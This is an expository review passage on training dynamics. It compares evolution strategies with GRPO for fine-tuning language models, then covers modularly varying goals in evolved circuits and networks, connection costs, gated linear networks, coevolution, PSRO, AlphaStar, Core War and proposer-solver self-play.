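Evolution strategies can work for language models despite these numbers. Sideways movement does little harm to the task if most directions in parameter space hardly affect the reward. Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned all the parameters of models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters using only 30 trials per step, whereas earlier work on much smaller networks had used thousands. Their main test was Countdown, in which a model must combine given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target, such as making 950 from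 100, 50, 6 and 3. Evolution strategies outperformed the reinforcement learning algorithms PPO and GRPO on all seven models. Qiu and colleagues used the same hyperparameters for evolution strategies on every model, but searched over a small grid of settings each time for the reinforcement learning runs.

To examine how 30 trials can be enough, Dailey and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on Countdown and on 4×4 Sudoku with σ = 0.001. For much of the training, all 30 perturbed models did worse than their parent, yet the parent kept improving. A rule that accepted only improvements would have rejected all of them and left the parent unchanged.

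In a space with billions of dimensions, the random perturbations that produce the offspring all have nearly the same length, so each offspring's score falls by about the same amount. If the parent scores 80 and two offspring score 61 and 59, standardising the scores removes the shared loss of about 20 and keeps the difference of 2, which shows the better direction. The parent avoids most of the shared loss because the update moves it a shorter distance. With the settings that Dailey and colleagues used, the update is about 11 times shorter than a perturbation, so damage that grows with the square of the distance is about 120 times smaller.

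Two of their variations support this account. With smaller perturbations, some offspring did beat the parent, but progress was slower because noise in the scores hid the differences. Moving a short way towards the best of the 30 also worked, but clearly less well than the weighted average. At this scale, evolution strategies improve a model by estimating a direction and do not depend on breeding from offspring that outperform their parent.

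### Scores on language models

Sarkar and colleagues' method, EGGROLL, made larger populations practical. It perturbs each weight matrix by the product of one column and one row of random numbers, so a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix needs 8,192 random numbers instead of 16.8 million. Kaya and Hashemi calculate in *EGGROLL, Unrolled* (2026) that this shortcut adds only 0.098% to the sampling variance at that width if the reward is locally linear. They also present a variant that needs one trial per direction instead of two. In tests on models of up to 14 billion parameters, with equal running time, the variant did better than EGGROLL in 11 of 14 settings and significantly worse in none.

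EGGROLL also raised the accuracy of a 14-billion-parameter RWKV-7 model from 13% to 30% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition and from 7% to 33% on AIME 2025. On HMMT, a harder competition, accuracy rose only from 11% to 13%. Sarkar and colleagues could not compare these results with GRPO because its optimiser needed too much memory at that model size.

Two replies compared evolution strategies with GRPO on smaller models, both training on 200 examples per task. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (Abdi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) used four mathematics and reasoning tasks. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (Hoy, Wang and Pan, 2026) used Countdown, mathematics, chemistry and reading comprehension.

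| Model | Task | Before (%) | Evolution strategies (%) | GRPO (%) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Countdown | 0.7 | 37.3 | 14.8 | Qiu and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Countdown | not given | 53.0 | 56.4 | Abdi and colleagues |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Countdown | 0.4 | 16.8 | 14.5 | Qiu and colleagues |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Countdown | not given | 15.2 | 37.6 | Abdi and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Countdown | 31.2 | 66.8 | 54.2 | Qiu and colleagues |
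| RWKV-7 1.5B | Countdown | not given | 35 | 23 | Sarkar and colleagues |
| Qwen3-4B | Countdown | 20.5 | 78.6 | 74.5 | Hoy and colleagues |
| Qwen3-4B | Mathematics | 61.8 | 74.0 | 68.8 | Hoy and colleagues |
| Qwen3-4B | Chemistry | 63.4 | 76.5 | 74.9 | Hoy and colleagues |

The first two rows cover the same model and task, but GRPO scored 14.8% in one study and 56.4% in the other. That difference is much larger than the one between the two methods in either study, so implementation, tuning or evaluation matters more here than the update rule. Abdi and colleagues found GRPO ahead in seven of eight comparisons, usually by a few points.

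The methods may also differ in ways that accuracy on a single attempt doesn't show. Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, compared GRPO and evolution strategies at equal computation using Pass@K, the chance that at least one of K attempts is correct. A model that always solves half the questions and never solves the rest scores 50% on both Pass@1 and Pass@16. A model that has a 40% chance of solving each question on any attempt scores lower on Pass@1 but almost 100% on Pass@16. GRPO gave larger average gains at K = 1, while evolution strategies did better at K = 16 and K = 32. After training on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, GRPO models scored below the untrained model at both K = 16 and K = 32 in 15 of 18 comparisons.

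### Forgetting under evolution strategies

Abdi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on Countdown and tracked its score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages. Under evolution strategies, Countdown accuracy levelled off after about 200 steps, but HellaSwag accuracy kept falling and ended about 10% below its best value. Under GRPO, HellaSwag accuracy stayed stable. After 500 steps, evolution strategies had moved the parameters about 1,000 times as far as GRPO had. This comparison used only one model and one measure of the abilities it had before training on Countdown.

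Hoy and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on their four tasks in turn, with 100 steps of evolution strategies on each. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 77.5% to 73.8%, whereas GRPO raised it to 78.3%. Evolution strategies did not make the model worse at everything, since they raised its score on an instruction-following test by 2.2 points, while GRPO lowered it by 1.3. Evolution strategies also reduced accuracy on earlier tasks. In a smaller replication with Llama-3.2-3B, Countdown accuracy fell from 37.4% after training on that task to 20.3% after training on the other three, while under GRPO it rose from 37.8% to 40.3%.

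Their explanation is that most of the movement is a random walk. If the reward is flat in nearly all directions, the sideways parts of the updates add up like coin tosses, and after T steps the expected squared distance from the starting point is

α²Td/N

With α = 0.00075, T = 400, N = 30 and 4 billion parameters, the formula gives a distance of 173. The measured distance was 173.0, compared with 1.84 for GRPO. According to the formula, running four times as many trials per step would halve the distance, but it would take four times as much compute.

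Researchers disagree about whether this drift causes the forgetting. Ba and colleagues attribute the earlier results to overfitting on small training sets, and report that models largely kept their other abilities under suitable settings. They also find that the gains on the task come from the largest parameter changes, which are a small share of the total, so most of the movement has little effect on the task. Hoy and colleagues, however, report that moving a model in a random direction harmed unrelated abilities about as much as moving it the same distance in the direction found by evolution strategies. Overfitting cannot explain the harm from a random direction. Both groups could be right if drift is harmless up to some distance and damaging beyond it. That would also fit Hoy and colleagues' finding that performance on earlier tasks fell more sharply when they ran 300 steps per task instead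 of 100.

Despite the drift, the two trained models were on the same peak. When Hoy and colleagues mixed their parameters in various proportions, accuracy stayed close to or above the level expected from the two models' own scores, with no drop in between. With a single fixed objective, then, the update rule seems to have little effect on how well a language model eventually does the task, but it has a large effect on the resources training uses and on abilities that the objective does not measure. Where the objective is flat, gradient descent leaves the parameters in place, while evolution strategies keep moving them at random.

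## Goals that vary but share their parts

The comparisons between evolution strategies and GRPO held the objective fixed and changed the update rule. In 2005, Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon of the Weizmann Institute instead used one evolutionary algorithm and compared a fixed goal with a goal that kept switching. Switching gave better results, but mainly when the goals shared sub-problems, a setup they called "modularly varying goals."

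### Circuits that change every 20 generations

The algorithm evolved logic circuits that consisted entirely of NAND gates. A NAND gate outputs 0 if both of its inputs are 1, and otherwise outputs 1. One of the goals was

(x XOR y) AND (w XOR z)

where XOR is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true. The other goal had OR in place of AND. Both goals need the same two XORs and differ only in how they combine them. A string of bits encoded each circuit's wiring, mutations changed the bits, and a circuit's fitness was the share of the 16 possible inputs for which it gave the right output. In the switching runs, the goal changed every 20 generations.

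No single circuit can satisfy both goals, because they require different outputs whenever exactly one of the XORs is true, which happens for 8 of the 16 inputs. A circuit that never changed could therefore average at most 12 correct outputs out of 16, so a lineage has to adapt after every switch to do better.

*An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues, 2009) summarises the 2005 experiments and a 2007 follow-up. Under a fixed goal, evolution typically produced compact circuits, such as one with 10 gates, that did not divide into separate parts. Under switching goals, it produced slightly larger circuits, such as one with 11 gates, in which two groups of gates each computed an XOR and a third group combined the results. When the goal changed, mutations rewired the third group from AND to OR or back.

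Evolution from random genomes to a perfect circuit also took fewer generations under switching, and the advantage was greater for harder goals. The speed-up grew roughly as T^0.7, where T is the median number of generations a goal takes when it stays fixed. A goal that takes 100 times as long as another when fixed would take about four times as long under switching. When the goals were random and changed over time, the population usually found no good solution to any of them, and there was rarely a speed-up.

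The benefit does not extend to changing environments in general. *The variability of evolvability* compared static and variable environments in 105 experimental set-ups and found that variability had mixed effects on the highest fitness populations reached.

### A model with two unknowns

Kashtan and colleagues wanted to know why switching helps, so they replaced the circuit with something simple enough to solve by hand. A 2 × 2 matrix A turns an input v into an output Av. A goal specifies the output u that a particular input should produce, and large matrix entries carry a small cost. Written as a loss to be lowered, the objective is

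‖Av − u‖² + ε × (sum of the squared entries of A)

Goal 1 requires the input (1, 1) to produce (1, 1). Goal 2 requires (1, −1) to produce (1, −1). The two rows of the matrix evolve independently, so we can follow just the first row, (a, b). Goal 1 needs a + b = 1, and goal 2 needs a − b = 1. Many rows satisfy each goal alone, but only (1, 0) satisfies both. The same reasoning gives (0, 1) for the second row, so A is the identity matrix. This is the modular solution, because each output depends on only one input.

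The matrix changes by gradient ascent on fitness, which is the same as gradient descent on this loss. Under goal 1, the sum s = a + b and the difference d = a − b follow separate equations:

ds/dt = 4 − (4 + 2ε)s

dd/dt = −2εd

With ε = 0.01, s approaches its final value at a rate of 4.02, so the remaining gap shrinks by a factor of about 2.7 every quarter of a time unit. The difference d shrinks at a rate of only 0.02, so the same reduction takes 50 time units. The goal does not constrain d, so only the small penalty on the entries pushes d towards zero, where the row is (½, ½) and the sum of squares is lowest.

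If the goals switch very fast, the matrix in effect follows the average of the two losses. For the first row, that average is

(a − 1)² + b² + ε(a² + b²)

Both a and b now approach their final values at a rate of 2 + 2ε, or 2.02, which is about a hundred times the previous slowest rate of 0.02.

| Training | Rates of approach | Final first row |
|---|---|---|
| Goal 1 alone | 4.02 and 0.02 | (0.498, 0.498) |
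| Goal 2 alone | 4.02 and 0.02 | (0.498, −0.498) |
| Fast switching between them | 2.02 and 2.02 | (0.990, 0) |

Switching does not have to be very fast. Suppose the row starts at (0, 2) and each goal stays in force for one time unit. Goal 1 moves the row to about (−0.47, 1.49), which nearly satisfies a + b = 1. Goal 2 then moves it to about (0.97, 0.03), close to the modular solution. The row still nearly satisfies a + b = 1 because goal 2 changes the difference d but barely changes the sum s. If each phase lasted 500 units instead, the row would drift to (½, ½) under goal 1 and lose its fit to goal 2. Kashtan and colleagues find that the speed-up requires a switching time shorter than about 1/ε, the time the slow drift takes.

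### What the speed-up measures

Gradient steps are enough to produce the effect in the model, which has no population, mating or selection among rivals. Kashtan and colleagues report similar results when they run genetic algorithms on it. If the model explains the advantage of modularly varying goals, a neural network trained by gradient descent could have the same advantage.

It also does not need changing goals, since switching quickly between two goals amounts to training on both at once. Goal 1 gives one equation for the two unknowns in each row, and goal 2 gives the second. More generally, a goal with k independent input-output pairs leaves N − k slow directions in a system with N inputs. Further goals remove the slow directions by adding more pairs, which would work equally well if the system received all the pairs together.

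A faster approach to the final matrix also doesn't mean that the system learns the task faster. Starting from (0, 2), training on goal 1 alone cuts the squared error for the first row from 1 to about 0.0002 within one time unit. The row then drifts slowly towards the form with the lowest loss. It takes about 115 time units to cover nine tenths of that distance, and the whole drift lowers the loss by only 0.02. The error on goal 1 falls about twice as fast with training on that goal alone as with switching, at rates of 4.02 and 2.02 respectively.

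In the solvable model, a harder goal is one with a smaller ε. Reducing ε from 0.01 to 0.001 raises the ratio of the slowest rates from about 100 to about 1,000, but the system learns to produce the right output just as quickly. The circuit experiments measured the time until a circuit computed the goal perfectly, so switching did speed up learning of the task there, a result the solvable model does not reproduce.

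Kashtan and colleagues acknowledge that the linear system differs from the circuits in two ways. It can satisfy both goals at once, which the circuits could not, and it has no local peaks where a population with a fixed goal could get stuck. They expect such peaks to make the advantage of switching goals larger. This is plausible, since a genome stuck on a peak under the AND goal may be on a slope under the OR goal, but the mathematics of the model does not show it.

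The model explains why random goals cause confusion. With three inputs and two input-output pairs per goal, the rows that satisfy one goal form a line in three-dimensional space, and two random lines almost never meet. Switching between random goals therefore leaves the row moving around the place where their lines come closest, which usually satisfies neither goal. Goals with the same modular structure have lines that meet. Some non-modular goals also share a solution, and switching between them leads to it just as quickly. The speed-up therefore depends on the goals sharing a solution, and modularity is one way to guarantee that.

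Real goals may share their structure without sharing an exact solution. Kashtan and colleagues tested two goals whose modular solutions differed slightly. The system quickly found the modular structure, then switched between the two solutions as the goal changed. If the goal stopped changing, modularity disappeared over a time of about 1/ε, because a non-modular matrix incurred a smaller penalty.

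### Adapting to goals that are new

A system that has seen two goals many times might adapt quickly only because it has stored both answers. In *Facilitated Variation*, Parter, Kashtan and Alon (2008) tested whether populations also adapt quickly to goals that are new to them. They evolved logic circuits and RNA molecules, whose sequence determines the shape they fold into. The target shape for the RNA was the 76-nucleotide cloverleaf of a natural transfer RNA. In runs where the goal switched, one of the target's hairpin loops at a time changed to an open loop or back.

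Genomes that had evolved under switching goals often adapted to a familiar goal within a single generation, usually through one or two mutations. These small genetic changes had large effects. For example, replacing an XOR with its opposite, EQ (true if both inputs are equal), changes about half of a circuit's outputs. Populations that had evolved under a fixed goal needed about a dozen times as many generations and about five times as many mutations to reach the same new goal.

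Parter and colleagues then set some goals that combined familiar sub-problems in a new way, and others that included one new sub-problem. They compared the two kinds of population by mixing them in equal numbers and letting them compete. If the two kinds did not differ, each should take over in about half the runs.

| New goal | Circuits: runs won by descendants of the switching population | RNA |
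|---|---|---|
| Familiar sub-problems, new combination | about 75% | about 68% |
| One unfamiliar sub-problem | about 70% | no significant difference in speed of adaptation |
| Random function | about 50% | not given |

The advantage is moderate, and it disappears for goals outside the family. Measurements of single mutations suggest that it arises in circuits because a mutation can change one module substantially without breaking the rest. In circuits from switching runs, a mutation in one module changed the outputs of other modules by 0.01 on average, against 0.04 in circuits from fixed-goal runs. Its effect on its own module was slightly larger, at 0.14 against 0.12. In RNA from switching runs, mutations also had larger effects within their own module, but their effects on other modules were about the same as in fixed-goal runs.

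Populations from switching runs adapted faster even though they were less genetically varied, so greater diversity does not explain their speed. Parter and colleagues found that much of the information about past goals was concentrated at a few genome positions, which they call genetic triggers. A change at one of these positions could turn an open loop into a hairpin because the rest of the sequence was already suited to forming one.

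The adaptable circuits usually had more gates than the best circuit for any one goal. When Parter and colleagues kept the goal fixed and added slight selection for smaller circuits, the circuits lost much of their adaptability within a few tens of generations.

### Connection costs

Networks can also become modular without changing goals. In *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) kept the goal fixed and penalized connections. Biological networks often face a similar penalty, because connections such as nerve fibres take up material and energy.

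The main task used an artificial retina of eight pixels. A small neural network had to report whether the left and right halves both contained certain patterns. In one treatment, selection depended only on the share of correct answers. In the other, it also favoured networks with shorter connections, although this second objective affected selection only 25% of the time. Each treatment had 50 runs of 25,000 generations.

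Clune and colleagues measured modularity with Q, a standard score that divides a network into groups and compares the number of connections inside them with the number expected by chance. Median Q was 0.42 with the connection cost and 0.18 without it. In 56% of the runs with the cost, and none of the runs without it, the most modular division of the network also separated the left pixels from the right ones. Median performance was 100% with the cost and 98% without it.

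The solvable model seems to contradict this result, since its cost on matrix entries favoured a non-modular solution. That cost was squared, and the sum of squares is 1 for the row (1, 0) but only ½ for (½, ½), so it favours spreading the weight over many small entries. A cost on the number of connections favours (1, 0) instead, because (1, 0) uses one connection and (½, ½) uses two. A count cannot distinguish (1, 0) from (0, 1), but a cost that increases with connection length can, if each input lies closest to its own output. Clune and colleagues tried both a length-based cost and a simple count, and both made their networks more modular.

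Networks that evolved with a connection cost also adapted faster to a related goal. When the task changed from patterns on both sides to a pattern on either side, they took a median of 3 generations to adapt, compared with 65 for those evolved without one. When the task changed in the opposite direction, the medians were 12 and 222.5. Their goal had never changed before, so this kind of adaptability doesn't require a history of varying goals.

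It is less certain that modularity itself caused the faster adaptation, because the connection cost also left the networks with fewer nodes and connections, which gave evolution fewer parameters to adjust. The cost even increased modularity on a task that needed information from all eight pixels at once, although less than on the retina task. A high Q therefore does not prove that a network's parts correspond to parts of its task.

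Clune and colleagues found that combining connection costs with varying goals produced more modular networks than either did alone. At their most effective, varying goals alone produced about as much modularity as the connection cost, but they produced less when the environment changed too slowly.

Other researchers have proposed further causes of modularity. In *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity*, Espinosa-Soto and Wagner (2010) simulated networks of genes that regulate each other, and found that modularity increased when selection required the networks to produce new patterns of gene activity for particular parts of the body or particular conditions. In *Mutation Rules and the Evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems*, Friedlander, Mayo and colleagues (2013) found that the form of mutation also matters. The usual simulated mutation, which adds a random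 number to the strength of an interaction, led to modularity only in special situations.

Alternating targets can also fail to produce modules. *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* reports simulations of gene networks with alternating targets, where modularity did not increase under any combination of parameters, even when only half of the genes had a changing target. The model differed from Espinosa-Soto and Wagner's in several ways, including that it presented the targets one after the other instead of together.

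### Attempts to repeat the result in neural networks

The 2005 experiments also included small neural networks evolved on the retina task, which reportedly became modular when the goal switched between patterns on both sides and a pattern on either side. In 2022 a small team tried to reproduce this result and mostly failed. Its networks stayed non-modular under both fixed and switching goals, across a wide range of mutation rates, selection methods and population sizes.

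This result was tentative and came from about ten weeks of part-time work, including a literature review. The team used a simpler method of choosing parents than the original experiment and did not try the logic circuits. Clune and colleagues found that switching goals increased modularity on the same retina task, so the effect has appeared outside the original group. Still, if the effect depends on details such as how the algorithm chooses parents, it is a weaker explanation for the modularity found throughout biology.

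The team suggested two possible reasons for the failure. Its search may never have found the modular solutions, or repeated switching between the same two goals may favour a network tuned to that switch. A tangled network in which one mutation turns the first answer into the second would adapt as well as a modular one. A better test of the second idea would draw each new goal from a large set of goals that share the same sub-problems and never repeat one, so that no network could be tuned to a specific switch.

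An informal experiment with gradient descent came close to this design. Its network received images of two handwritten digits side by side. In one version, it had to output their sum, x + y. In the other, it had to output ax + by, where a and b were random non-zero whole numbers between −8 and 8 that changed every 10 passes through the data. The network did not receive a and b as inputs. For the last 10 of 100 passes, a and b were both 1, so both versions ended with the same task.

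A modular network would process the two digits separately and combine them only at the end, so changing one digit should leave much of the network's activity unchanged. To test this, the experimenter replaced one digit and measured how much the activations changed relative to their size. The change averaged about 0.68 for the network with a fixed goal and about 0.55 for the one with varying goals, roughly a fifth less.

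This is weak evidence in favour of varying goals. Each average came from about four runs, and one or two runs with varying goals failed to learn anything. The measure is also indirect, since activations could change less for reasons other than separate processing. It would be useful to also train the network with a and b as inputs and all the goals shuffled together. If it became equally modular, the benefit would come from the variety of goals and not from changing them over time.

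### Fast gates and slow weights

Stronger evidence that gradient descent can produce modules comes from Sandbrink, Bauer and colleagues (2024), in *Flexible task abstractions emerge in linear networks with fast and bounded units*. Their basic network has several weight matrices, each multiplied by a single number called a gate. With two of them, the output is

y = c₁W₁x + c₂W₂x

Training alternates between tasks in blocks, and each task is to reproduce the outputs of a different fixed matrix. The network receives no signal that the task has changed. Gradient descent adjusts both the weights and the gates, but it adjusts the gates faster. A penalty discourages negative gates and keeps the gates' total size close to 1.

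At first, both weight matrices changed whenever the task did, overwriting what they had learned in the previous block. After several switches, each matrix came to represent one task. From then on, the network adapted faster and faster, mainly by changing its gates. Sandbrink and colleagues call the gate patterns task abstractions, because they indicate which task is current regardless of the input. A comparison network without the faster gates and the penalty kept relearning each task.

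In a simplified case, the correct output is (1, 0) for task 1 and (0, 1) for task 2. The first matrix already produces (1, 0), the second produces (0, 1), and their gates are 1 and 0. When the task changes from 1 to 2, the error is (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1). The gradient step changes each gate in proportion to the dot product of this error with the output of its matrix. These products are −1 and 1, so the first gate closes and the second opens.

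The same step also pushes the first matrix towards the new task in proportion to its gate, so the matrix keeps most of what it learned if the gate closes quickly. Fast gates therefore help keep the weights specialised, which in turn helps the gates switch. If both matrices had produced (1, 0), both gates would have received the same push and could not have selected one matrix over the other.

Sandbrink and colleagues derive how much specialisation survives in a symmetric case with two tasks. If complete specialisation is 1, then halfway through a switch, when both gates are equal, it falls to

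√(1 − τ_c/(2τ_w))

where τ_c and τ_w are the time constants of the gates and the weights, and a smaller constant means faster learning. If both learn at the same speed, specialisation falls to 0.71. With the constants from their main simulation, 0.03 and 1.3, it stays above 0.99.

The network could also reuse its modules. After learning tasks A, B and C in alternating blocks, it learned the sums A + B, A + C and B + C much faster than the comparison network. With a separate gate for each row of a matrix, it also adapted quickly to tasks that combined rows from different matrices. These tests resemble Parter and colleagues' work on new combinations of familiar sub-problems, but use gradient descent instead of evolution.

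Longer blocks led to more specialisation for the same total training time. When a model with a single parameter x alternated between goals at 1 and −1, long phases only made it forget the previous goal, because it had nowhere to store it. Here the second matrix can store it. The blocks also carry information that shuffled data would lack. Two of the tasks may require different outputs for the same input, so a network without a task label can identify the current task only from its recent errors. In Kashtan and colleagues' linear model, by contrast, training on both goals together worked as well as switching.

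The designers supplied much of the structure in advance, including the separate matrices and their gates. To test whether this was necessary, Sandbrink and colleagues trained an ordinary two-layer linear network whose second layer was regularised and learned faster than the first. The first layer also developed units specialised for each task, and the second layer learned to select them. However, linear networks are much simpler than those used in practice.

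In a small test on a non-linear network, they first trained an image network to about 90% accuracy on handwritten digits, then added the gated layers near its output. Training then alternated between the normal labels and a rearranged set in which, for example, an image of a 3 had the label 6. After the first few switches, the gated network quickly recovered its accuracy on the normal labels each time they returned, while the comparison network had to relearn them.

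### When separate modules matter

Built-in modules do not always improve learning. In *When Does Structure Matter in Continual Learning?*, Korte, Pedersen and colleagues (2026) built a recurrent network (one that carries information from step to step) that sent each task to its own module. The two modules shared only an output layer. A second network processed both tasks in a single module. Because the modules were built in, the experiment tested their effect on learning, not whether changing goals create them.

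Each network learned task A, then task B, and then returned to A. In each task, it mapped images of plants, represented by simple codes, to positions on a dial, one for summer and one for winter. The angle between the two positions was the same for every plant in a task. Task B used new plants, and its angle was the same as task A's, slightly different, or very different.

Korte and colleagues also varied the size of the initial weights. Networks with large initial weights tend to keep high-dimensional representations, in which activity varies in many independent directions. This left enough room to represent both tasks without much interference, so the modular and single networks performed similarly. With small initial weights, activity was confined to a few directions, and the single network lost more accuracy on task A than the modular network did after learning a very different task B.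 The single network's answers on task A shifted most towards the rule for task B when the two angles differed only slightly. The modular network had little interference in any condition.

In the low-dimensional case, the modular network also arranged its representations by task similarity. They stayed closely aligned when the angle was the same and separated as the difference grew. The single network showed this pattern less clearly. But the size of the initial weights also affects how easily a network trains, so dimensionality may not explain the whole difference. Korte and colleagues also tested only one return to an earlier task, whereas the circuits in the 2005 experiments had to adapt through thousands of switches.

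## Objectives that move because other learners move

Korte and colleagues chose the tasks for their networks and decided when to change them, as Kashtan and Alon had done for their circuits. A designer can avoid both decisions by letting a second learner change the task. In coevolution, each population's fitness depends on another population that is also evolving. In self-play, the second learner is a copy or past version of the first, and it may set tasks instead of competing. As in the Go example, the scoring rule stays fixed, but points become harder to earn as the other side improves.

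Cuckoo finches, for example, lay their eggs in the nests of another bird and do best when their eggs resemble the host's. The simulations in *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* turn this contest into two populations of gene networks. Each network settles into a pattern of activity across ten genes, and D is the average squared difference between a parasite's pattern and that of a randomly chosen host. The two fitness rules are

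parasite: e^(−D/α)

host: e^(−(1 − D)/α)

where a smaller α means stronger selection. Nobody specified a target pattern. Under strong selection, both populations began to alternate between one pattern and its opposite by about generation 100. The parasites matched the hosts, the hosts flipped, and the parasites flipped after them. Eventually about 8% of mutations could cause a flip. The fixed rules kept making new demands, but the populations met them with the same two patterns over and over.

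### Beating the latest opponent

Rock-paper-scissors shows how any learner can keep beating its latest opponent without improving overall. Suppose a player starts with rock and trains each new version to beat the last, so it replaces rock with paper, paper with scissors, and scissors with rock. Each version always beats the one before it, yet the third replacement is identical to the original. Against a fixed panel of all three moves, every version wins one game, draws one and loses one, so the player's average score never improves.

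Gradient steps can do worse than go round in circles. Let one learner control x and try to lower the product xy, while another controls y and tries to raise it. The equilibrium is at (0, 0), where neither can gain by moving alone. Simultaneous gradient steps of size 0.1 give

x ← x − 0.1y

y ← y + 0.1x

Squaring and adding the new values cancels the cross terms and leaves 1.01(x² + y²). The distance from equilibrium therefore grows by a factor of √1.01 at each step, and by 1.01^50, or about 1.64, in 100 steps. Both learners follow the correct gradient, but together they spiral outwards, completing a turn about every 63 steps. Smaller steps slow the spiral without reversing it. If the learners take turns, so that y responds to the new x, the distance stays bounded, but they still circle the equilibrium without settling there.

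In the tracking example, the lake warmed and cooled regardless of the program's estimate, so a better-chosen step size helped. With two learners, each one's update changes the other's next update.

### Training against the past

An old remedy is to train against a record of past opponents instead of only the latest one. In fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951, a player chooses the best reply to the average of all its opponent's past moves. Suppose a rock-paper-scissors player starts with rock, treats its own record as the opponent, and repeats its last move when two replies tie. It then plays 3 papers, 6 scissors, 9 rocks and 12 papers. The stretches grow longer, but the record slowly approaches a third of each move, a mix that no opponent can exploit. If a win counts 1 and a loss −1, the best reply to the record gains 1 point per round at the start and only 0.16 after these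 31 rounds.

Policy-space response oracles (PSRO, 2017) extended this idea to strategies that have to be learned. PSRO keeps a population of policies and adds to it one at a time (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, *Digital Red Queen*, 2026). To add one, it has all the policies play each other and records the average results in a table. It uses the table to calculate an equilibrium mix, a set of probabilities for drawing policies such that no member of the population can beat the mix on average. It then trains a new policy against opponents drawn from that mix and adds it to the population.

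If the first policy always plays rock, the second will play paper. The equilibrium mix of rock and paper is paper alone, so the third policy plays scissors. With all three in the population, the equilibrium mix is one third of each. No reply beats this mix on average, so the procedure can stop. Most games need far more policies, and a population of 100 has 4,950 pairs to test.

DeepMind's AlphaStar, which reached Grandmaster level at the strategy game StarCraft II in 2019, trained in a league of specialised learners. They all started by imitating human games. The main agents then trained against themselves and against frozen past versions of every learner in the league, with more games against the opponents that beat them most often. A second group, the main exploiters, trained only to defeat the main agents, and a third looked for strategies that defeated the league as a whole. Frozen copies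 of all these learners joined the league at intervals, and exploiters often returned to their starting parameters to look for a different weakness. An exploiter did not have to play well in general to be useful. Even an early attack that worked only against the current main agent forced that agent to learn the defence, and the exploiter's frozen copy stayed in the league to test whether the agent had forgotten it.

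### Programs that fight in a simulated computer

Kumar and colleagues tested a much simpler version of this remedy on Core War, a programming game from 1984. Programs called warriors share a circular memory, typically of 8,000 cells, and try to make each other crash. The memory holds both instructions and data, so a warrior can overwrite an opponent's next instruction with one that stops it. Warriors can also copy themselves around the memory or search for opponents before attacking.

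A run starts with one warrior. In the first round, a language model (GPT-4.1 mini) writes and mutates programs, and an evolutionary algorithm selects those that do best against this warrior, using an archive to keep them varied. The winner joins the opponents, and the next round evolves a warrior against all of them together. Older warriors never change. At each moment of a battle, the surviving warriors split that moment's points equally. If two warriors compete for two points and one crashes halfway through, the survivor finishes with 1.5 points and the other with 0.5.

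As a baseline, Kumar and colleagues evolved a separate warrior against each of 294 human-written programs for a single round. Together, these specialists beat or tied with 96.3% of the human programs, but the average specialist beat or tied with only 27.9%. They then ran the multi-round version 96 times, from different human-written starting warriors, and tested the winners one-on-one against a set of 317 human programs. On average, warriors from later rounds beat or tied with a larger share of these unseen programs. One warrior they describe reached 84.5%.

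This share rose even when each warrior faced only the previous winner. Facing more past winners had a larger effect on cycling, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Facing ten past winners instead of one cut the number of these cycles by 77%.

These results do not show how much of the improvement comes from opponents that change. Later rounds start from the earlier winners, so they build on more search, and rounds with a longer history also face more varied opponents. A useful control would use the same amount of computation to train against a fixed set of equally varied opponents.

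The independent runs also came to behave more alike. Kumar and colleagues recorded each warrior's scores against all the human programs, and these profiles varied less between runs in later rounds, although the source code stayed as varied as before. The researchers compare this convergence to the separate evolution of eyes in mammals and insects. The tendency is weak, since it appears only in statistics over many runs, and their fitted curve implies that full convergence would take an exponential number of rounds. Change also slowed within each run, but the method partly guarantees this, because each new winner makes up a smaller share of the opposition.

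### Proposers and solvers

A mathematics problem has no opponent, unlike a game of Core War, so self-play for language models often divides the work between a proposer, which writes tasks, and a solver, which attempts them. Both usually start from the same model, whereas some systems use a separate designer to generate the environments.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, train a single model as both proposer and solver and use a Python interpreter as the judge. The proposer writes a program and an input, and the interpreter runs them twice to find the output and check that it is the same each time. Depending on the task, the solver has to predict the output, find an input that produces a given output, or reconstruct a program from examples of what it does.

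*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trains two copies of a model separately, one to propose mathematics questions and one to solve them. The solver answers each question ten times, and its most common answer becomes the label, so no interpreter is needed. The solver trains only on questions where three to seven of the ten answers match the label.

Let p be the solver's success rate on a task or, in R-Zero, the share of its answers that match the label. *Absolute Zero* rewards the proposer with 1 − p, but gives no reward for tasks the solver always or never solves. *R-Zero* rewards the proposer with 1 − 2|p − ½|, minus a penalty for questions that resemble others in the same batch.

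| Solver's success rate (p) | Proposer's reward in *Absolute Zero* | Proposer's reward in *R-Zero*, before the penalty | Variance of a 0-or-1 solver reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Zhao and colleagues say they want tasks of moderate difficulty, but their reward is highest for the hardest tasks the solver can solve. R-Zero's reward does peak at moderate difficulty, because R-Zero trains its solver with GRPO, under which the solver learns nothing from a question if all the sampled answers earn the same reward. The variance of the reward is p(1 − p), where p is the solver's chance of success, so it is largest when half the answers succeed. Huang and colleagues also cite a theoretical result in which this variance sets a minimum distance between the solver and the best policy, so a high variance guarantees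 that the solver can still improve.

In *Dr. Zero* (2026), which describes a model that searches for information, simple questions earn the proposer less and less reward as the solver improves. The same reward rule therefore favors harder questions over time. In *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025), the solver received new questions after every ten steps, and its accuracy on its training questions dropped sharply each time. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) reports the same pattern of rises and resets in a three-round run.

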